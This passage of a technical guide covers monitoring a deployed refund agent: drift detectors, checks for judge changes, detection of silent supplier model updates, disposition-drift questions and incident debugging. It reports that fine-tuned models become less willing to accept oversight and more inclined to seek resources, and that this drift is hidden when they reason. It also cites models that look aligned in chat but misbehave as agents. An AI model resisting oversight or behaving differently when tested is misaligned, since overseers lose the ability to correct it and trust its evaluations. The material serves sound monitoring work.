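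Because R̄ₜ averages over the whole period, this rule is slow to raise an alarm when a problem follows a long healthy stretch. Suppose the refund agent fails 5% of the time for ten months and then 10% of the time, and the shop tolerates a rise of 2 percentage points. Even with perfect data, the average takes almost seven more months to pass 7%. The shop should start a new period after every release, and perhaps every month, and use a stricter threshold to allow for the restarts.

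The method needs true outcomes, which are scarce. Zhang and colleagues combine a few of them with many scores from a judge. Suppose the judge marks 8% of 1,000 conversations as failures. Staff check another 100 and find 6 failures, while the judge marks 9. The judge overstates failures by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% − 3% = 5%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes it less precise. Other methods use no true outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Amoukou and colleagues, which trains a second model to estimate the monitored model's errors. Zhang and colleagues object that this method's false-alarm guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

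#### WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, run two betting monitors side by side to find out what kind of shift has occurred:

1. When the true answer for a new case arrives, the main monitor measures how strange the case is, for example by the size of the model's error.
2. It calculates the share of reference cases that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
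3. It bets against that pattern, so its money grows if unusually large errors keep arriving.
4. A second monitor does the same for the inputs alone, using their distance from earlier inputs.
5. If the second monitor detects a change, the main monitor gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs.

The weight in step 5 is the new frequency of an input divided by its old frequency. If disputed refunds rise from 10% to 40% of requests, each earlier dispute counts four times as much, and every other case counts two-thirds as much. A higher error rate is then normal, because disputes were always harder. The main monitor raises an alarm only if there are more errors than the new mix explains.

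| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis | Example on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild change in inputs | More disputes, handled as well as before |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too different from earlier ones | Claims about burns, which the reference cases don't include |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept drift | The same requests now need a different answer |

Prinster and colleagues tested this on images and on data about medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. After a mild shift in the medical data, ordinary betting monitors raised needless alarms, but WATCH didn't. To detect a harmful change, WATCH needed 116 to 190 cases on average, while the method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks the error rate directly, needed 537 to 803. The advantage was much smaller when both methods only had to control the average run length, and it disappeared on the bicycle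 data. The researchers later added a necessary condition that was missing from the paper's main theorem, and they report that the experiments are unaffected.

WATCH has not been tested on agents, and it assumes that the monitored model stays the same. A silent update to the refund agent's model would also produce errors without any change in the inputs, and anyone using the table would mistake it for concept drift. The diagnosis also cannot be made until the true outcomes are known.

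### Learning what to monitor

All these methods require someone to choose a measure in advance. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, published in October, let a program choose it during monitoring. Before each new message, the program looks at the earlier ones, guesses what may have changed, and picks a score that would be higher after that change. It then compares the new message's score with the average score of a calibration set, a small sample from before the monitoring began:

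rₜ = fₜ(Xₜ) − average of fₜ over the calibration set

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) · (1 + λ · rₜ)

Here fₜ is the chosen score, Xₜ the new message and λ the size of the bet. Suppose 3 of the 30 messages in the calibration set mention burns, and the program guesses that the share has since risen. With λ = 0.5, a new message about a burn multiplies the money by 1.45, and any other message multiplies it by 0.95. If 10% of messages still mention burns, the average multiplier is 1, so the wrong guess earns nothing on average. The program can change its guess any number of times, provided that it does so before reading the next message and never uses the calibration set to make the guess.

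The program can look for changes in embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, or have a language model propose yes/no questions. Zhou and colleagues tried both on restaurant reviews in which mentions of the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The language model soon proposed a question about atmosphere, and its monitor detected the change faster than the other practical ones. A fixed monitor that the researchers had set to watch for the right topic was slower, apparently because the sample texts they wrote for it described the topic poorly. On photographs of birds, where the colour of bills or crowns changed, combining the two approaches was fastest.

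The third test used real clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors compared notes from the 60 days before and after the supplier updated the model. Embeddings detected the change faster than questions, probably because the update had altered the whole structure of the notes. But the questions were more useful to the staff because they showed that doctors deleted less unnecessary text after the update. Many of the doctors also reported that the notes had improved.

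The alarm in that test was therefore correct, even though nothing was wrong. The language model's question may also describe something that changed at the same time as the real cause. The false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows, though 30 examples were enough in the experiments. The refund shop could use such a monitor to suggest new groups to follow, while still basing the alarm that wakes an engineer on failures.

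### When the judge itself changes

Suppose the refund agent's failure rate, as scored by an automated judge, rises from 5% to 10%. The agent may have gotten worse, or the judge may have become stricter, since its supplier can update it without notice. If the shop guesses wrong, it could roll back an agent that was working well or leave a bad one running. A judge that becomes more lenient can also hide a real decline in the agent.

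*Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) separates the two cases with items whose correct scores never change. Its main monitor combines a cheap judge's scores for every response with a strong judge's scores for a sample, much as Zhang and colleagues combine a judge with staff checks. The monitor runs a separate bet for each combination of topic and scoring criterion. In a test where quality fell slightly on one topic, bets pooled across topics never detected the fall, while separate bets detected it in almost three-quarters of runs when the strong judge scored 30% of responses.

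Li then adds a check on the strong judge:

1. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of items, called anchors. In the main setup there are 200.
2. The current judge scores all the anchors once, which gives its usual gap from the human scores.
3. During monitoring, after every fifth response, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.
4. A second e-process bets that the gap has changed. It runs in both directions, so it can detect a stricter or a more lenient judge.
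5. If the main monitor raises an alarm first, the team waits for a set number of further responses, called the guard window, before it decides on the cause.

With scores from 0 to 1, the gap for an anchor is

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

If the judge's usual gap is q, the bet on a stricter judge multiplies its money by

1 + λ · (q − g)

Suppose staff scored a recorded refund conversation 0.75 and the judge normally agrees, so q = 0.5. After an update, the judge scores it 0.50, and g falls to 0.375. With λ = 1, the money is multiplied by 1.125. With five scoring criteria, two directions and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.1 = 100. If the judge's score fell by the same amount on every anchor, the alarm would go off after 40 anchors, or about 200 responses.

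The result is one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| None | Neither monitor has raised an alarm |
| Judge | The anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within the guard window after it |
| System | The main monitor raises an alarm and the guard window passes without one from the anchors |

A worse agent can't affect the anchors, because they are old responses with old labels. If only the agent changes, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is at most 10%, however long the guard window is. The opposite mistake, wrongly blaming the agent, happens when a stricter judge sets off the main monitor and the anchors don't reveal the change within the window.

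### Two real judge changes

Li tested the method on 1,498 answers from an AI assistant and 1,498 summaries of online posts, all with human scores. Each condition had 60 simulated runs of 1,200 responses, with a change after the 300th response. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The first change silently replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, mostly by 0.02 to 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1. The anchors detected this in all 60 runs on the assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, typically after about 500 responses. With only 50 anchors and one check every 20 responses, they detected it in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The method never attributed the change to the system, but this is weak evidence because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them.

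The second change, a harder test, kept the same judge model but gave it a new prompt telling it to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Scores fell by up to 0.15 on the answers and 0.23 on the summaries, enough to set off the main monitor. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the system got worse at the same time, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs too.

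| Guard window | System wrongly blamed, assistant answers | System wrongly blamed, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 responses | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 responses | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 responses | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Waiting longer reduced the errors without affecting how often the method detected a system that had really got worse. The refund shop takes about a day to produce 300 responses, so the wait is acceptable if staff approve the riskier refunds in the meantime. The anchors were faster on the summaries because the judge's scores had moved further.

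Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. One was a rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every anchor, which Li describes as the usual practice in industry. The other was Page–Hinkley, with a threshold set using 60 runs with no change.

| | E-process | Rolling z-test | Page–Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms without any change, answers | 3% | 75% | 8% |
| False alarms without any change, summaries | 3% | 67% | 3% |
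| Lenient judge detected, answers | 97% | 73% | 8% |
| Lenient judge detected, summaries | 83% | 83% | 40% |
| Strict judge detected, answers | 97% | 73% | 65% |
| Strict judge detected, summaries | 100% | 83% | 100% |

The z-test was the fastest of the three, but most unchanged runs also produced an alarm, so an alarm from it is little evidence of a change. On the assistant answers, it raised an alarm before the judge had changed in 16 of 60 runs. Page–Hinkley kept false alarms low and detected the larger changes, though more slowly than the e-process.

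The main setup cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every response. The cheap judge made up 0.125 of that 0.64, the sampled strong scores about 0.30 and the anchors about 0.20. With a guard window of 300 responses, the cost on the assistant answers rose to between 0.68 and 0.71. A version that cost 0.21 missed most declines in the system.

At Li's prices, a strong judge call costs about $0.0016, so scoring all 10,000 of the shop's monthly requests would cost $16. An agent's traces would cost more to score because they are much longer than the study's short texts, but the shop could probably still afford to score every request. Having staff label 200 conversations may well cost more than the judge. If the shop scored everything, it would need more frequent anchor checks, because a main monitor with more data also reacts faster to a changed judge.

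### Stale labels, missing topics and simultaneous changes

The anchors work only while the human scores remain correct. Suppose the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14. If the agent refunded a purchase on day 20 in an old conversation, that was correct when staff scored it but would be wrong today. A judge that has received the new policy will give the conversation a lower score, and the anchor monitor will report that the judge has changed. After every policy change, the shop has to relabel the affected anchors and then remeasure the usual gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. It could also attach to each anchor the policy that applied at the time, so that the judge uses the same rules as the staff did.

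Anchors can also miss a change that affects only some conversations. Li pools all topics in the anchor monitor, assuming that a judge usually changes everywhere at once. If the new judge is stricter only about injuries and 2 of the 200 anchors mention an injury, the average gap will barely move. The main monitor might then raise an alarm for injury claims, and the verdict would wrongly be "system". The shop should include enough anchors for each of the request types that could cost it the most, and add new ones when customers bring new problems or the agent's tools change. Each addition requires a new baseline.

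When the agent and the judge change together and both alarms fall within the window, the verdict is "judge". Li chose this deliberately, since scores from a changed judge can't prove that the agent is worse. But the agent may still be worse. A supplier that updates a whole family of models could easily change both the agent and the judge in the same week, especially if the shop uses related models for both. After a "judge" verdict, staff should score a random sample of recent conversations themselves and compare the failure rate with the baseline.

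The method was tested on two judge changes within one supplier's models and on simulated streams of short texts. Fresh staff reviews are a useful second safeguard. If staff already review random conversations every day, the correction by Zhang and colleagues can use those labels to adjust for a changed judge, and it covers current requests and policy. But it needs a constant supply of new labels, while the anchors need 200 labels once and occasional updates. The shop could use the anchors for a quick warning and the staff reviews to find out how often the agent really fails.

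## Detecting a silent change in the underlying model

When the anchors indicate that the system has changed, the shop still has to find out which part. It has records of its own prompts, tools and policies, but the model runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change it without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls an update silent if it materially affects behaviour and the supplier does not disclose it publicly.

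A model changes when the supplier trains it further, or stores its weights at lower numerical precision to make it cheaper to run. The supplier can also change the model's behavior without changing its weights, by editing hidden instructions, adjusting safety filters, shortening the model's reasoning or routing some requests to a different model. New chips or serving software can alter the outputs too. Some changes are accidents or sabotage. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when the version of Grok on X ran with altered hidden instructions. Bugs in how Anthropic served its models that year went undetected for weeks.

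### What a version name guarantees

An alias such as `gpt-5` points to whichever version the supplier currently chooses. DeepSeek, for example, has pointed `deepseek-chat` to several different models since May 2024. A snapshot name such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` refers to one dated version, so using it protects against a planned switch to a newer one. But the supplier can still change the filters, routing or hardware behind it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes this as drift within a single nominal model, because the supplier considers the model unchanged. Setting the temperature to 0 makes answers less random but doesn't prevent these changes.

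Abraham and Bucknall checked what nine suppliers disclose. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, five documented names that customers can pin, and two published a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering requests is the one evaluated in the published safety tests. The survey covers only public information, so suppliers may keep better records internally.

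The refund shop should request the model by its snapshot name and log the model name returned with each reply. To catch changes that don't alter the name, it has to test the model's behaviour.

### GPT-4 in 2023 and ChatGPT-5 in 2025

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known comparison of this kind, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The versions had separate dated names, so the study measured how much successive versions can differ and did not catch a silent update.

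| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with the surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answering opinion questions instead of declining | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answering questions as a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Less of GPT-4's code ran in June than in March because the format of its replies had changed. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for code only, and the marks stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, more of its programs passed the tests than in March, so the drop was not the loss of ability that many readers inferred. Format probably also explains part of the search agent's gain, because its harness rejected March replies that did not follow a fixed layout.

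*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objects that the mathematics test in the first version of Chen and colleagues' study contained only primes. On 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 still mostly answered "prime" and the June version mostly answered "composite", so both seemed to be guessing. Chen and colleagues now report that the March version scored 84% on an equal mix of primes and composites. Both findings can be right, because the critics used composites with no factor below 30, while about four in five of the study's randomly chosen composites would be divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which makes them easy to recognise.

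The critics distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, since further training can change the behaviour while the capability remains. If the refund agent's tool calls fail because the model now formats them differently, customers lose out just as they would if it could no longer make the calls, but the shop may only need to adjust a prompt or the code that reads them.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that the behaviour of `gpt-5-chat-latest` changed greatly between August and October 2025, although its name stayed the same. In October, the researchers ran 14 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. They compared the results with a benchmark's August results for the same opening messages. In August, harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, outweighed helpful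 behaviour, such as suggesting outside help, by about 10 to 1. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour. An older model tested in the same way, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, behaved about the same in both months, so the simulated user and the judge probably did not cause the reversal.

The size of the change is less certain. The 10 to 1 ratio comes from an automated judge, and human graders' scores for the October conversations put helpful behaviour ahead by only about 2.6 to 1. The change was an improvement in this case, and OpenAI broke no promise by making it, because its documentation says that this model name points to the version currently used in ChatGPT.

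### Model equality testing

Running a full benchmark every day is expensive. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test only whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. For the refund agent's model, the test would work like this:

1. While the agent is healthy, the shop sends the model 25 fixed prompts, ten times each, and stores the 250 answers.
2. Later, it sends the same prompts again with the same settings.
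3. It compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. It averages this similarity within the old answers, within the new answers and between the two sets.
5. It shuffles the old and new answers together, splits them at random and recalculates the distance, a thousand times over. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the shop concludes that the model has changed.

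The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD = k(old, old) + k(new, new) − 2 · k(old, new)

where k is the average similarity. If 40% of positions match within each set but only 24% match between the sets, the distance is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.48 = 0.32. If nothing has changed, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to 0.

In simulations with open models, the test used ten answers per prompt and had a median power of 77.4% against reduced precision and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. It always detected a swap to a different model, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than $1.

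The test needs only the model's text and a set of reference answers to compare it with. Outsiders have no copy of a closed model's weights, so the shop must collect the reference answers before the model changes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, adds that passing the test does not certify that a supplier serves the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

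An agent's choice of tool may be more informative than its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) puts a model in a few situations with tools, records which tool it picks and applies the same kind of test. It detected a difference in all 630 pairs of models it compared. The refund shop could store conversations that end just after `get_order` and count how often the model next calls `fetch_policy`, `process_refund` or `escalate_to_human`.

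### Log-probability tracking

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest ones, called log-probabilities, which reveal much more than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues introduced a way to track them in December 2025:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output with its log-probabilities. Suppliers that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
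2. Repeat the request, for example every hour. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, just as runs at temperature 0 can differ.
3. For each token, average the log-probabilities over the old samples and over the new ones.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all n tokens.
5. Shuffle the samples as in model equality testing to find out whether chance could explain the result.

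With aᵢ and bᵢ for the old and new averages of token i, the result of step 4 is

S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If one token's value changes from −0.10 to −0.16 and another's from −2.40 to −2.00, S is (0.06 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.23. A prompt unrelated to refunds can reveal a change in the model because further training or lower precision usually affects all of a model's weights.

To compare the methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. Many of the changes were tiny, such as one more step of training. Accuracy here is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one.

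| | Model equality testing | Log-probability tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Data compared | Up to 50 tokens of text for each of 25 prompts | Log-probabilities of one token for one prompt |
| Access needed | Text only | Log-probabilities |
| Accuracy (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Smallest share of weights whose removal it reliably detected | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |
| Cost of sending every prompt once an hour for a year | $146 | $0.14 |

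The main obstacle is limited access to log-probabilities, which only 23% of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned. For the others, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change in the model can then change which token it outputs. Finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most endpoints, and monitoring the endpoints cost about one-thirtieth as much as with other text-only methods.

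Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No supplier confirmed a change. Two said they could not share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

Testing with a one-letter prompt can also miss changes. The supplier might send only long refund conversations to a different model, change only the length of answers, or send only a fraction of requests elsewhere. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that partial substitution is hard to detect because honest suppliers' undocumented settings also shift the outputs. Its method first adjusts for a shift common to all answers, then counts the answers that are still unusually improbable for the claimed model.

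### Changes that do no harm

Neither model equality testing nor log-probability tracking shows whether a change is harmful. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens' text differed, probably because of a superficial change to how the software splits text into tokens. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance and differences in accuracy on programming tasks (R² = 0.39). Sometimes the distance was large because two poor models gave different wrong answers. An alarm is therefore a reason to run the refund scenarios, which can show whether customers would be worse off.

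### Measuring a change in disposition

Scenarios check particular tasks, but further training can also shift a model's general tendencies, such as whether it accepts correction or seeks more access than it needs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls these tendencies the model's disposition and measures them with three groups of questions:

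- Self-interest: does the model decline resources or access that its task doesn't require? (30 questions in six wordings each)
- Oversight: does it accept being stopped or modified? (30 questions in six wordings each)
- Harmful requests: does it refuse them? (35 questions in one wording each)

A second language model labels each answer, and drift is the percentage-point change in the share labeled aligned. Kaplan estimates the error by resampling whole questions rather than individual wordings.

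In the null test, each model version answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers differed significantly for 2 of 40 versions, about as many as expected by chance. At the usual power of 80%, the test could detect a drift of about 3 points in a model that gave aligned answers 95% of the time, and of 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the labelling, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge.

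To create drift of known strength, Kaplan trained models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The comparison model received the same questions with only correct answers. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers, and this changed the results dramatically:

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
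| Self-interest drift, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest drift, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off and its weights unchanged, it gave aligned answers on self-interest 30 points less often. Measurements of the model's internal state also changed steadily with the share of harmful answers in its training data. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, drifted by 19 points when trained on 75% harmful answers.

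In a separate experiment at 75%, letting the model reason for just 256 tokens hid most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler seemed to hide some of the drift, but less of it, and that result is uncertain. The model did not appear to be concealing bad intentions, because its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take over again. Part of the effect may come from the scale, since all versions score close to 100% aligned when they reason.

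The reasoning setting is therefore part of the refund agent's baseline. If the shop shortens the model's reasoning to save money, an older change in disposition could surface even though the weights are the same. The supplier could also cause this by reducing the computing budget for answers, which Abraham and Bucknall list among the things that can change silently.

The evidence comes from two small open models that Kaplan trained deliberately, and supplier updates may have different effects. The questions were in chat format and looked like tests, so they may not predict what an agent does with tools. Kaplan cites earlier work in which safety training made a model look aligned in chat while it still misbehaved as an agent. The shop should therefore write its own questions as refund conversations with tools, testing, for example, whether the agent accepts a correction from staff or respects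 the $100 limit. It should include some questions that the healthy agent sometimes fails, since differences are hard to see when scores are near 100%. If the supplier allows it, the shop should run the questions with reasoning both on and off.

The shop should also report each group of questions separately. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found no significant change across seven tendencies combined, even though one of them, self-interest, had fallen by about 18 points.

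### A schedule for the refund agent

A cheap detector can run all the time and trigger the more expensive tests:

| When | Test |
|---|---|
| Every hour | One-token request for log-probabilities, or near-tied prompts if the supplier does not return them |
| Every week | Model equality test on 25 stored refund conversations, comparing wording and tool choices |
| After an alarm or an announced update, and every month | The full set of refund scenarios |
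| After a confirmed change, and every three months | Disposition questions with reasoning on and off |

The weekly and monthly tests run even without an alarm because the hourly request can miss a change. The hourly check needs a strict threshold, since a test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's samples with the previous day's and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Comparing neighbouring days can miss a change if the supplier moves customers to a new model gradually, so the shop should also compare each day with a fixed baseline.

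After a silent change, the shop can no longer run the old model beside the new one, so it has to run the full set of scenarios several times beforehand, while the agent is working well, and store the results. Stored results are a weaker comparison than simultaneous runs. Kaplan saw differences of up to about 3 points when the same model ran on different servers.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) recommends grouping tests by type of risk and blocking an update until it meets a set standard for each. In exploratory experiments on several model versions, targeted tests revealed declines that overall scores did not show. The shop can hold back a new snapshot this way, but a silent update is already serving customers when the alarm goes off, so the shop should run the scenarios about wrong payments first, within the hour, and the rest later that day. If the results match the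 stored ones, the shop can save the new log-probabilities as the baseline for the hourly check.

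## Finding the cause and responding

Suppose the monitor reports on a Tuesday morning that the refund agent's wrong payments have risen from one a week to five a day. The shop then has eight things to do, roughly in this order:

1. Check that the data and the judge are sound.
2. Limit the harm.
3. Find out which requests the problem affects.
4. List everything that changed before it began.
5. Reproduce the failure in the test environment.
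6. Restore the changed parts one at a time to find the cause.
7. Fix the cause.
8. Confirm that the failures have stopped.

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers to limit the harm before they look for the cause, although they often want to start with the cause. New pilots likewise learn to keep the plane flying before they work out what is wrong with it.

### From the alarm to a list of suspects

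The first check should take only minutes. An engineer compares ten of the flagged conversations with the payment records to see whether money moved, and looks at the anchor scores if the alarm came from a judge. Missing data can also cause a false alarm. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives the example of a program that allocates electrical power among data centres. It treated a missing record as zero capacity and reported an unsupported 200-kilowatt shortage. Similarly, a dashboard that treats a missing approval record as "not approved" would count correct refunds as wrong.

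If the payment records confirm even one large wrong payment, the shop can immediately lower the limit for automatic refunds. It should copy the logs, the agent's memory and the policy documents before changing anything else, because a restart or rollback may destroy this evidence.

The next step is to break the failures down by task type, tool, version and conversation length. If nearly all the wrong payments are above $100 and come from conversations of more than 40 messages, the agent is probably losing track of the $100 limit in long conversations.

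Google's engineers have found that a working system tends to keep working until something changes, such as its configuration or load. The list of changes should therefore cover the shop's own releases, its suppliers' announcements, edits to the policy and any unusual shift in what customers ask. Timing alone is weak evidence of the cause, since a fault may stay hidden until a particular kind of conversation triggers it.

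### A record for each release

The list is much easier to write if every release has a record of its exact parts. Song calls this record a release manifest and makes it the unit of rollback, so a team restores a whole combination that worked. If the shop restored only last month's system prompt, the prompt might name a tool field that no longer exists. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes permissions and approval policies in the record, because they also determine what an agent can do.

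| Part | Release 30 | Release 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot of May 12 | Same |
| System prompt | Version 18 | Same |
| Model that writes summaries | The main model | A cheaper model |
| Length of summaries | Up to 300 words | Up to 60 words |
| Tool definitions | Version 9 | Version 10, with a new description of `get_order` |
| Policy documents and search index | June 1 | Same |
| Permissions | Automatic refunds up to $100 | Same |

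A second record links each conversation to the release that handled it and to its inputs, tool results and blocked actions. When a supplier retires a model and forces a switch, Song treats the switch as a new release that needs its own tests, even though nobody has edited code. The shop should also note which parts it could not restore, such as a model the supplier has withdrawn.

### Restoring one part at a time

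To reproduce the failure, engineers run each recorded conversation many times in the test environment, because results vary from run to run. If Release 30 now fails as often as Release 31, the cause is probably a change missing from the release record. The supplier may have changed the model without announcing it, or a tool may have started to behave differently.

Finding the first wrong step in a failed trace can narrow the search for the cause, but if a language model identifies the step, a person should check its answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a benchmark, Who&When, on which even leading models of the time were poor at locating that step. A later method, AgentRx, generates rules that a correct run should satisfy and then checks every step against them.

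The next tests change one part at a time. These invented results are for 100 runs of each version:

| Version | Wrong payments |
|---|---|
| Release 30 | 1 |
| Release 31 | 31 |
| Release 31 with the old summary model | 3 |
| Release 31 with the old summary length | 2 |
| Release 31 with the old tool definitions | 30 |
| Release 30 with only the new summary model | 2 |
| Release 30 with only the new summary length | 3 |
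| Release 30 with only the new tool definitions | 1 |

The cheaper model and the shorter summaries cause the failure only in combination. An engineer who only tested each change by adding it to Release 30 would have wrongly ruled out both. Removing individual changes from Release 31 can also mislead, because if two changes each cause the failure alone, removing one won't help much while the other remains. For ten changes, adding and removing each one individually requires testing 22 versions, including the two complete releases, while testing every combination requires 1,024.

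If only one of many changes caused the failure, repeatedly halving the list is faster than testing the changes one at a time. Engineers revert half of the changes, check whether the failure disappears, and continue with the half that contains the cause. Finding the cause among sixteen changes takes four rounds.

A test meant to change one part of an agent may also change something else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a stored skill also shortens the prompt, so a different result may come from the shorter prompt rather than the missing skill. Engineers can test this by replacing the deleted text with neutral text of the same length.

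### Claude's serving bugs in 2025

Between August and early September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes them to the infrastructure that runs the models.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | Fix from September 4 |
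| Corrupted output | August 25 | A wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally produced very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Rollback on September 2 |
| Dropped tokens | August 25 or 26 | New code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token | Rollbacks from September 4 |

The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load balancing change increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

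A fault in so few requests hardly moves an overall average. If it touches a share s of requests and raises their failure rate from f₀ to f₁, the overall failure rate rises by

s · (f₁ − f₀) ≤ s

If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall failure rate can rise by at most 0.8 percentage points, and only if every affected request fails and would otherwise have succeeded. If the affected requests failed 25% of the time instead of 5%, the overall rate would rise by 0.16 points, and detecting that would take roughly 300,000 requests per period. Comparing failure rates between the two types of server directly would take only about 50 requests from each.

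The share of users affected was much larger than the share of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to the load change.

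The dropped tokens came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the root cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on. A list of changes should therefore include removed safeguards.

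### The Claude Code regressions of 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On March 4, the default reasoning effort went from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. Anthropic reversed this on April 7.
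- On March 26, Anthropic began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The program should have done this once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn. Claude kept working while it lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, a new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless a task needed more detail. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

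The bug in clearing old reasoning got past code reviews, automated tests and staff who used the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, many staff were using a different build from the public one, and two unrelated internal changes made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause. A second symptom was easier to measure. The system reprocessed text that it would normally have reused, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

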